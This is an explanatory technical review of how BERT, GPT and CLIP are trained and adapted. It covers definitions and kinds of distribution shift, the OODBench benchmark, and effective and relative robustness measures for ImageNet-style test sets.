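# Foundation models and out-of-distribution robustness: BERT, GPT and CLIP

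## Foundation models: how BERT, GPT and CLIP are trained and used

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its developers train once on large and varied data, and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. BERT (Google, 2018), the GPT series (OpenAI, from 2018) and CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) are the standard early examples. BERT turns text into numerical features, GPT continues a text, and CLIP relates images to text. Because many products depend on a few such models, it matters how these models behave on data that differ from their training data (distribution shift). An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as a named reference training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

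The term "foundation model" comes from a group at Stanford University. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) define it as any model that developers train on broad data, usually by large-scale self-supervision, and that people can then adapt to many different tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data itself. For example, a program hides a word and the model has to predict it. People don't need to label the data, so the cost of annotation no longer limits how much can be used. Such a model is called a "foundation" because it is an unfinished base for others to build on.

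The Stanford group identifies two characteristics of these models, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training instead of from explicit design. GPT-3, for example, can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, though its developers never trained it specifically to do so. Later writers often use "emergent" more narrowly, for abilities that large models have and small ones lack, and they dispute how real that pattern is. Homogenisation means that many products are built on one model. By 2021 almost every leading language-processing system was an adaptation of BERT or one of a handful of similar models, and Google's search engine used BERT as one of its signals. Improvements and flaws in a base model both reach everything built on it, so a weakness on unfamiliar inputs could surface in several unrelated applications at once.

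### Three training objectives

All three models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so the vector for "bank" depends on whether "river" or "loan" appears nearby. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training changes them step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are.

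BERT's main objective is to predict masked words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, illustrate it with the sentence "my dog is hairy". The training program selects 15% of all tokens at random. It replaces a selected token with a blank marker 80% of the time and with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. The model then assigns a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000. If "hairy" was the selected token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "hairy". The random and unchanged words are included because the blank marker never appears when people use the model. Since any token might be one the model has to predict, it must keep a context-dependent vector for every token. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so if "dog" were masked, the model could use the words "is hairy"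 to its right. A second, smaller objective is to predict whether one passage followed another in the source document or came from somewhere else.

GPT predicts the next word. From the same sentence it gets a series of exercises: given "my", predict "dog"; given "my dog", predict "is"; given "my dog is", predict "hairy". Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, write the quantity to maximise as

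$$L(U)=\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $U$ is the training text, $u_i$ its $i$-th token, $k$ the number of earlier tokens the model may use, and $\Theta$ the model's parameters. A mask inside the attention operation blocks everything to the right of the current position, since otherwise the answer would be in plain view. The same objective makes GPT a generator: append the predicted token to the text, predict again, and so on.

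Devlin and colleagues designed the smaller BERT to have the same size as the first GPT and almost the same architecture, which makes the effect of the training objective fairly easy to isolate. They trained a left-to-right model and a masked-word model on BERT's data, both without the passage-order task, and then fine-tuned them. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, the left-to-right model scored 77.8 and the masked-word model 87.9. The scores were 77.5 and 86.5 on recognising paraphrases, and 92.1 and 92.6 on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Context from both sides helped most on tasks that required comparing parts of a text.

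CLIP matches images to captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first trained a model to write out each caption, but it learned slowly. A simpler model that predicted which words the caption contained, but not their order, learned to recognise object classes three times faster. Replacing word prediction with matching made learning four times faster again.

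Take a batch of three pairs: a photograph of a dog, one of a bicycle and one of a bowl of soup, each with its caption. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. A learned linear map carries both kinds of vector into a shared space, where the program scales them to length 1. This gives a three-by-three grid of similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training pushes the diagonal up and the other six entries down. For a batch of $N$ pairs the contrastive loss is

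$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th image, $v_i$ is the vector of its caption, and $j$ runs over the whole batch. The product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image $i$ among all $N$ captions, and the second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption $i$. The factor $1/2N$ averages over the two directions and the $N$ pairs. The temperature $\tau$, which training adjusts along with the weights, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

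In an invented example, the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the right caption and 0.20 and 0.10 to the other two. If $\tau$ is 0.07, its starting value in CLIP, the right caption gets a probability of about 0.77. The first logarithm is then about −0.26, and the minus sign in front of the sum makes its contribution to the loss positive. At $\tau=0.01$, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, the same similarities would give a probability above 0.999. Real batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

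### Sizes and training data

| Model | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | about 110 million | BooksCorpus: over 7,000 unpublished books, about 800 million words |
| BERT (2018) | 110 million and 340 million | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, together 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia |
| CLIP (2021) | 63 million in the base text encoder, plus one of eight image encoders | 400 million image–text pairs from the internet |

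Between 2018 and 2020, the models in the table changed more in scale than in method. For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT's objective and most of its design and enlarged everything else. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the training mix. Brown and colleagues filtered it by similarity to collections they considered good and removed near-duplicates. They sampled the smaller collections more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. They also tried to remove text that overlapped with their benchmarks, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much.

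To make CLIP's training data broad, Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Five of the eight CLIP models use a ResNet as image encoder, a convolutional network that slides small learned filters across the picture. The other three use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The text encoder is a transformer with GPT-style one-directional attention. The three model families therefore differ mainly in their objective and data.

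### From matching captions to naming objects

CLIP can classify images without further training, even though its training doesn't use a fixed list of object classes. The user writes each class name into a short caption, such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder turns the captions into vectors, the image encoder turns the image into a vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose caption vector is closest to the image vector. Dividing the similarities by $\tau$ and normalising them, as in the loss, gives a probability for each class.

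On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. Accuracy depends partly on how the captions are worded. A class name alone can be ambiguous, since ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes. It is also a somewhat unfamiliar input, because the captions in the training data were mostly full sentences. The "A photo of a" template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over class names alone, and averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5.

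### Four ways of using a pretrained model

Zero-shot use means applying the model to a task without any training examples for that task. CLIP does this when it classifies images using only the class names, and GPT-3 does it when it answers an instruction that includes no examples.

In-context learning means specifying a task in the prompt, with instructions, examples or both, without changing the model's weights. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit in its context window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

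A linear probe does involve training, but only of a thin layer on top. The model turns each input $x$ into its representation $f(x)$, the vector of internal features, and a linear classifier learns to predict the label from it:

$$P(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}(W f(x)+b)$$

Training changes only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A probe measures how readily a simple classifier can use what the representation contains. Zero-shot CLIP has nearly the same form, except that the text encoder supplies $W$ and there is no $b$, so Radford and colleagues could compare the two directly. Over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched the average accuracy of a probe trained on the same features with four labelled examples per class. A probe trained on all the labels was usually 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP.

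Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on data for a narrower purpose. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT by adding a single output layer and updating every parameter. This took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors for any task in their paper. The method does well on benchmarks, but Brown and colleagues point out that it needs a new labelled dataset for every task, often with thousands of examples, and that a large model trained on narrow data may learn patterns that hold only in that data.

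### The three lines by 2026

Language transformers are now usually either encoders, like BERT, or decoders, like GPT (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Large decoders have become increasingly popular. Encoders are still used to search, classify documents and recognize names in text, where, according to *moBERTo* (2026), they offer a good balance of accuracy, speed and cost. The current reference design, ModernBERT, is hardly larger than the original BERT, with about 150 or 350 million parameters (*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, 2026). According to *BERTomelo* (2026), it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, several hundred times as many as BERT, and has a context window of 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512. Another model, mmBERT, extends the design to more than 1,800 languages (*MoganBert-TR*, 2026).

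CLIP is now used as a component of larger systems, such as chatbots that accept images. These chatbots need an encoder to turn pictures into vectors, and *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) finds that encoders with a CLIP-type objective are the most common choice. Two prominent descendants of CLIP are MetaCLIP, which has more and better training data according to *CLIP Tricks You* (2026), and SigLIP, which changes the loss. SigLIP scores each image–caption pair on its own as a match or a mismatch, instead of normalising over the whole batch. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still draws its candidate encoders from the second versions of these families.

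### The Stanford claim about robustness

Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2021 that broad pretraining is a promising general remedy for distribution shift. Their argument involves three distributions: the broad one that the pretraining data come from, the ID distribution that the labelled examples for a task come from, and the OOD distribution on which people use the model. One of their examples is a system that estimates poverty from satellite images. Its developers might pretrain it on unlabelled images from around the world, fine-tune it on labelled images from Nigeria, and apply it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. Because the pretraining images include Malawi, the features learned from them may carry over even though the labelled images include none from there.

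Bommasani and colleagues' most striking evidence that foundation models are more robust comes from CLIP. CLIP and a standard ResNet-50 both score 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP scores 6 points higher on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, and 35 points higher on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings. Earlier methods, including larger models and training on deliberately altered images, had improved results on such tests very little. The comparison does not show what causes the difference, since the two models differ in data, objective and size. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence was largely empirical and the mechanism poorly understood. One hypothesis they cite is that pretraining makes the representations of different domains more similar, so that a classifier trained on one also works on another.

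They expected some robustness problems to remain after pretraining. One was spurious correlations. If cows in the training pictures nearly always stand on grass, a model may use the grass to recognise the cow, and fail when the cow is on a beach. Diverse data can supply counterexamples, but if the pretraining data has the same bias, the model learns it, and size alone does not remove it. Another problem was change over time, because a language model's facts and vocabulary stop at the date of its training data. They also doubted that a model that handles one kind of image well will handle all kinds well. Zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite pictures, and pretraining on ImageNet had brought large models little benefit on medical scans.

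## What "out of distribution" means for a model trained on the web

A data distribution describes which examples turn up and how often. Let $P(x,y)$ be the distribution behind the training examples, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct output, and let $Q(x,y)$ be the distribution behind the examples that the model meets later. Distribution shift means that $P\neq Q$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes its cost as

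$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

where $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$ are the model's average losses on the two distributions and $\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$ is the price of moving from one to the other. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between the loss on a finite training sample and $R_P(f)$. It puts no bound on $\Delta$, which can be large even when $R_P(f)$ is close to zero.

### Kinds of shift

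Any joint distribution can be factored in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)P(y\mid x)=P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and several kinds of shift are named after the factor that changes. Suppose a model is trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays at one hospital and then used at another.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | A different scanner produces images with more contrast |
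| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | An epidemic makes pneumonia more common |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | Nothing in particular | Doctors record pneumonia by a stricter criterion |
| Subpopulation shift | The mixture of groups | The rule linking $x$ to $y$ | More of the patients are children |
| New classes | The set of possible $y$ | Perhaps the old classes | Some patients have a disease that the training labels did not include |

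Label shift changes the right answer for ambiguous inputs. Suppose the findings on an X-ray are four times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.4/(0.4+0.9), or about 31%, that this patient has it. If half of patients have it, the probability is 80%.

The labels in the table are easy to misapply. Calling the new scanner a covariate shift assumes that the same image still warrants the same diagnosis. If the scanner also hides small lesions, a clear-looking image is now weaker evidence of health, so $P(y\mid x)$ has changed too. Zhao considers the most common mistake to be naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable.

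*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) points out that some authors reserve "OOD" for new classes, while others include changes of style or context. In its example, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, is given pictures of house numbers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a case closer to the training data, in which a model trained on some dog breeds is given others. Both examples depend on a closed list of training classes, which a model trained on web captions does not have. Such a model has also probably seen house numbers and most dog breeds.

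### Natural and synthetic, rare and absent

A natural shift appears in newly collected data. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet Sketch are natural shifts relative to ImageNet. A synthetic shift is made by altering existing data by computer, for instance by blurring photographs. Synthetic shifts let researchers control the strength of the change and keep the existing labels, but real changes tend to occur several at a time.

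Synthetic shifts can also guarantee that an input is new. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain essentially no typos, so misspellings should be new to the model. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words. The model reads single characters, so a typo can't also change how the text splits into tokens. The same guarantee is impossible for a model trained on the web, where misspellings are common.

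More data from the same source helps with inputs that were rare in training, but not with inputs that had no probability at all. A kind of picture that makes up one in a million images would appear about once among ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, but about 400 times among CLIP's 400 million. For regions that the source never reaches, Zhao proves an impossibility result, roughly as follows. Let $A$ be a set of inputs with $P(A)=0$ and $Q(A)>0$. Suppose two worlds agree everywhere outside $A$ and give opposite yes-or-no labels to every input inside it. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a learning method produces the same model. On each input in $A$, that model is wrong in exactly one of the worlds. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least $Q(A)$, so at least one of them is $Q(A)/2$ or more.

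The proof assumes that the labels in $A$ can vary freely, but in practice they usually can't. For example, a drawing of a dog shares its outline with photographs of dogs, and people label both "dog". A model can generalise to a truly new region when a regularity like this connects that region to the old one and the model has learned it.

### Three distributions to compare with

For a classifier trained once on one dataset, "OOD" means outside that dataset's distribution. For an adapted foundation model, it can refer to any of at least three distributions, which Bommasani and colleagues distinguished: pretraining, adaptation and deployment. In their satellite example, a picture of Malawi is OOD relative to the labelled images but in distribution for the pretraining set, and it is the kind of picture the deployed system is meant to handle. A benchmark can also be OOD relative to deployment,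 for example if it consists of exam questions and users mostly want help with emails.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, turn this into a definition. They split adaptation further, into training on instructions with model answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and sometimes fine-tuning for a particular use. An input $x$ is OOD to stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if

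$$p_{D^{(k)}}(x)<\tau_k$$

where $D^{(k)}$ is the distribution of the data at stage $k$ and $\tau_k$ is a threshold. One of their examples is a coding instruction in an unusual format. The pretraining data may cover the format and the code, while the instruction data do not. If the model then fails, it probably has the knowledge and has trouble following the instruction, so more facts would be the wrong remedy.

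This position paper argues more broadly that some of these shifts require systems that can search, use tools and check their own output. Its definition is useful even if one rejects that claim, but it leaves the threshold open, and a strict enough threshold makes almost any input OOD to something. CLIP research uses a simpler convention that is just as easy to misread. There, "OOD" usually means OOD to ImageNet, even when the model being tested never trained on ImageNet's labels.

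### Four hard cases

Blurred photographs are common on the web, so moderate blur is almost certainly ID to CLIP's pretraining. It may still be OOD to a later stage, such as when a shop fine-tunes the model on sharp pictures of its products. A drop in accuracy wouldn't show whether blur is OOD, because blur destroys information, and even a person who has seen thousands of blurred number plates can't read some of them.

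A pencil sketch of a pangolin is OOD for a model trained only on photographs. This is a covariate shift, because the image looks different but the correct label is still "pangolin". It is less clear whether the sketch is OOD for a model pretrained on the web, whose training data may include photographs of pangolins and sketches of other animals but no sketches of pangolins. Checking this requires searching the pretraining data for sketches, as researchers have done for CLIP-like models to test for domain contamination.

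Text about events after the training cut-off shows a weakness in the definition above. "Who is the prime minister?" is an ordinary sentence, as probable under the pretraining distribution after an election as before it, so it is ID judged by $p(x)$ alone. But the correct answer has changed. This is a concept shift relative to pretraining, and it is visible only when $x$ and $y$ are considered together. A question that names a new law or product can also have unfamiliar wording. Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting the model using only the incoming questions cannot repair such gaps, because the questions don't contain the missing facts. The model has to get them from a document search or from further training on newer text.

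The last case is a new combination of familiar instructions, such as a request to summarise a contract as a sonnet in Welsh. The instruction data may include many summaries, many sonnets and plenty of Welsh, but no request for all three. The request is then ID with respect to each part but OOD with respect to the distribution of whole requests. Counting every new combination as OOD would be useless, since nearly every long text is a sequence of words that nobody has written before. One has to specify the level at which the combination is new, such as the level of tasks rather than exact wording. Wang and colleagues use "compositional shift" for a related but broader case in which several things change at once, as when a doctor asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients. They cite evidence that when shifts coincide, methods designed for a single shift lose more performance than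 the sum of their losses under each shift alone.

### Why language models make this harder

An image classifier gets a picture and returns a label, but a language model's test also includes a way of asking and a way of marking the answer. Zhao treats all of these as part of the distribution and sketches it as

$$Q_{\text{eval}}=Q_{\text{prompt}}\times Q_{\text{format}}\times Q_{\text{score}}$$

Here the factors stand for the questions, the form in which they appear, and the scoring rule. The product is only schematic, since in practice the form often depends on the question, but it explains how a model can seem to fail on familiar material. If the answer key lists "Paris" and the model answers "The capital is Paris", an exact-match program gives no credit, while a human marker would give it. Likewise, a model that developers tuned to score well with one automated judge may score worse with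 another on the same questions.

Interaction with users also shifts the distribution, because users change how they write prompts after seeing what works, and developers may train the next version on the resulting conversations. Examples in a prompt can bring an unfamiliar task closer to something the model has learned, but unrepresentative ones can point it to the wrong pattern. Zhao therefore compares robustness in deployed language models to monitoring a changing system, where a single certificate soon goes out of date.

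Outsiders also usually can't inspect the training data. Wang and colleagues call a distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. The pretraining data of commercial models often fall into the last two groups. Even a complete copy wouldn't cleanly separate ID from OOD, because training on such varied text has blurred the boundary, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes. The small model trained on clean stories avoids both problems, but it is very unlike the models people use.

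### OODBench: a definition without the training data

In *OODBench* (February 2026), Lin, Bai and colleagues try to define OOD items for chatbots that accept images, without knowing what those chatbots were trained on. They argue that looking for unseen categories no longer works for such models. They look instead for common objects that training probably covered badly, either because the object has little to do with the picture's main subject or because it appears in an unusual form.

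They took labelled photographs from two general collections, COCO and LVIS, and two collections of street scenes for driving research. Two pretrained models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each picture matched the name of each object. The idea behind this comes from CLIP's contrastive loss. For a perfectly trained model, the score of image $x$ and caption $c$ would be

$$f^*(x,c)=\tau\log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}+b(x)$$

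where $\tau$ is the temperature and $b(x)$ depends only on the image. The logarithm measures how much more often the image and the caption go together than they would by chance. Lin and colleagues flag an object if its score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher. Objects flagged by only one of the two models go into a simpler set, OOD-S, with about 22,000 items. Those flagged by both go into a harder one, OOD-H, with about 18,000. The researchers then checked samples by hand. For the ID set they paired images and categories at random and threw out the flagged pairs.

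Each item yields two questions, whether the image contains the object and whether it does not, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

| Model | ID | OOD-S | OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |

GPT-4o falls by about 19 points on the first OOD set and 27 on the second, and Gemini by 19 and 28. On OOD-H, both models lose roughly two thirds of their advantage over guessing. Both are old models, and newer ones may do better, but the drop is large for questions about everyday objects like cars and chairs.

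It is less certain whether these items are unfamiliar or merely hard. The selection procedure finds objects that image–text models match poorly with their names. A wristwatch at the edge of a beach photograph would qualify, because hardly anyone would caption the picture "a wristwatch". But the watch would also be small, so a model trained on many pictures of watches could still miss it. The ranking rule adds to the doubt. As the formula is written, only one object in a picture can have the highest score, so the rule flags nearly everything else in a crowded scene.

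Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by applying the same selection to COCO's training images and examining 50 open models that had trained on COCO and whose data they could check. For each flagged object, they searched the text that accompanied the image in a model's training data for any mention of it. They could be 95% confident that the overlap was at most 5% for 49 of the 50 models, but at most 2% for only 27. The result shows that training text rarely named these objects, but the models had still trained on the images themselves. A further test found the flagged training items statistically indistinguishable from the flagged COCO items in the benchmark. This supports applying the first result to the benchmark, but it also means that the benchmark images come from a familiar source. The researchers could not search the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini, so they inferred OOD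 status from the drop in accuracy, which hard items would also cause.

They also compared OOD-H with conventionally hard items, such as blurred, partly hidden and low-resolution pictures, which they regard as in-distribution. Using only COCO images, they collected objects that a separate object detector was unsure about and tested nine models on both sets. Accuracy fell by between 6 points (Gemini) and 33 points (LLaVA-NeXT) on the detector's hard items, and by about 12 to 28 points on OOD-H. The models that lost most on one set tended to lose less on the other. Only 206 of the 5,079 COCO items in OOD-H, about 4%, were also among the detector's hard items. This is decent evidence that the two sets are difficult in different ways, but not that one of them is unfamiliar, because a detector's uncertainty is only one kind of difficulty. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with other image–text models changed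 the results little, but those models also match a whole picture to a short text, so they may have the same weaknesses.

The COCO part of OODBench is in distribution relative to the images that many open models trained on, but plausibly out of distribution relative to the pairs of images and descriptions from which they learned to name things. Outsiders cannot check either claim for GPT-4o or Gemini.

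## Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Ranking models by their accuracy on the OOD test sets is a misleading way to compare robustness, because a model that is better on ImageNet is usually better on those sets too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is a point ahead on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. The second model's small lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general. Comparing the robustness of the two requires knowing what OOD accuracy to expect at a given ID accuracy.

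### The ImageNet test sets

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 classified wrongly |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
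| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test pictures with computer-made noise, blur, fog, snow or compression |

ImageNet-C is a synthetic shift and the other five are natural ones.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 to check whether years of tuning models on the same test images had inflated their scores. They took pictures uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. Models lost between 11 and 14 percentage points on the resulting 10,000 images, but their ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on ImageNet went along with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, whereas the newest models should have gained little on the new images if developers had merely fitted them to the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the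 new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models almost regained their original scores. Humans do about equally well on both sets, so an ideal classifier should too.

### The straight line

Recht and colleagues summarised their results in a formula, with accuracies in per cent:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{V2}}=1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}-20.2$$

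For ResNet-152, which scores 78.3% on ImageNet, the formula gives 66.7%, and the measured figure was 67.0%. It can't hold over the whole range, though, since it gives a negative accuracy to any model below about 18%. Later studies therefore stretch both axes, usually with the logit function

$$\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

On this scale, the step from 90% to 95% is almost twice as long as the one from 50% to 60%. The probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, has nearly the same effect.

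Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, most of them synthetic alterations of various kinds and strengths. They fitted a line on logit axes to the 78 models trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness. The fit had an $r^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, where 1 means all the points lie exactly on the line.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern outside ImageNet, testing more than 3,000 models and plotting their accuracies on probit axes.

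| Reference data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Photographs from cameras in other places | 66 pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
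| The same | The same | 63 trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Existing theory only limits how far apart a model's two accuracies can be, and does not predict that models will fall on a line rather than scatter within that limit.

### Effective and relative robustness

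Taori and colleagues used the line as a baseline. Let $x$ be a model's ID accuracy as a fraction. The baseline function $\beta$ gives the OOD accuracy that an ordinary model would have at that level:

$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and expit, the inverse of logit, turns the result back into an accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above the baseline:

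$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so $\beta(0.75)$ is about 0.63. CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so a CLIP model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 69% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness would be 0.69 − 0.63 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. We can compare the two hypothetical models above in the same way. If their shifted test set were ImageNetV2, Recht's formula would give baselines of 68.6% and 79.7%. The model that scored 75% on the shifted test set would be 6.4 points above its baseline, and the model that scored 76% would be 3.7 points below its baseline.

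A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse on the reference set, because this lowers the baseline. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure. Relative robustness is the change in OOD accuracy that a modification brings, where $f$ is the original model and $f'$ the modified one:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)$$

The two measures gave opposite results for adversarially trained models, which learn from images that an algorithm has altered to fool them. On a test of whether models stayed correct across nearly identical video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points. They were less accurate than the ordinary model, even on the shifted frames.

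Few techniques did well on either measure. On the newly collected test sets, the models above the line were mainly those trained on much more data, and even their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures was about 1.5 points above. Another, trained on 300 million images collected by Google, was slightly below it. Robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicted robustness to natural ones, with a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

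CLIP's 6 points were therefore unusual. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven naturally shifted datasets by up to 75%. But the advantage depends on the shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms the advantage on natural shifts but generally finds none on the other shifts in its benchmark. In Miller and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10.2, two CLIP models were only slightly above the line.

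### Why a smaller training set leaves a model on the line

Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the images. Models trained on less data were less accurate on both test sets, but all of them stayed on the line. Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet to between a half and a thirty-second of its images, and in another experiment reduced the number of classes. Both experiments had the same outcome on ImageNetV2.

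A random subset contains roughly the same mixture of pictures as the full set. If 90% of the cows in the full set stand on grass, about 90% of those in the subset do too. A model trained on the subset learns the patterns less precisely, but it gets no new evidence about which patterns will still hold after a distribution shift.

Miller and colleagues make this exact in a simplified setting. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and each input is a vector of $d$ numbers scattered around a class centre $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the input by a weight vector $\theta$ and predicts the sign of the result. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the classifier's ID accuracy is

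$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

Now let the shift shrink or stretch $\mu$ by a factor $a$, move it a distance $k$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiply the spread by $g$. Substituting the new values and applying the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{k}{g\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

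Without the last term, this is a straight line on probit axes with slope $a/g$. The last term measures how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. If the training data contain no information about that direction, any alignment is accidental, and two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. The term is then typically of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it nearly vanishes for large $d$. With $a=0.7$ and $g=1$, for example, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy would get about 87.5% OOD, and one with 80% would get about 72%.

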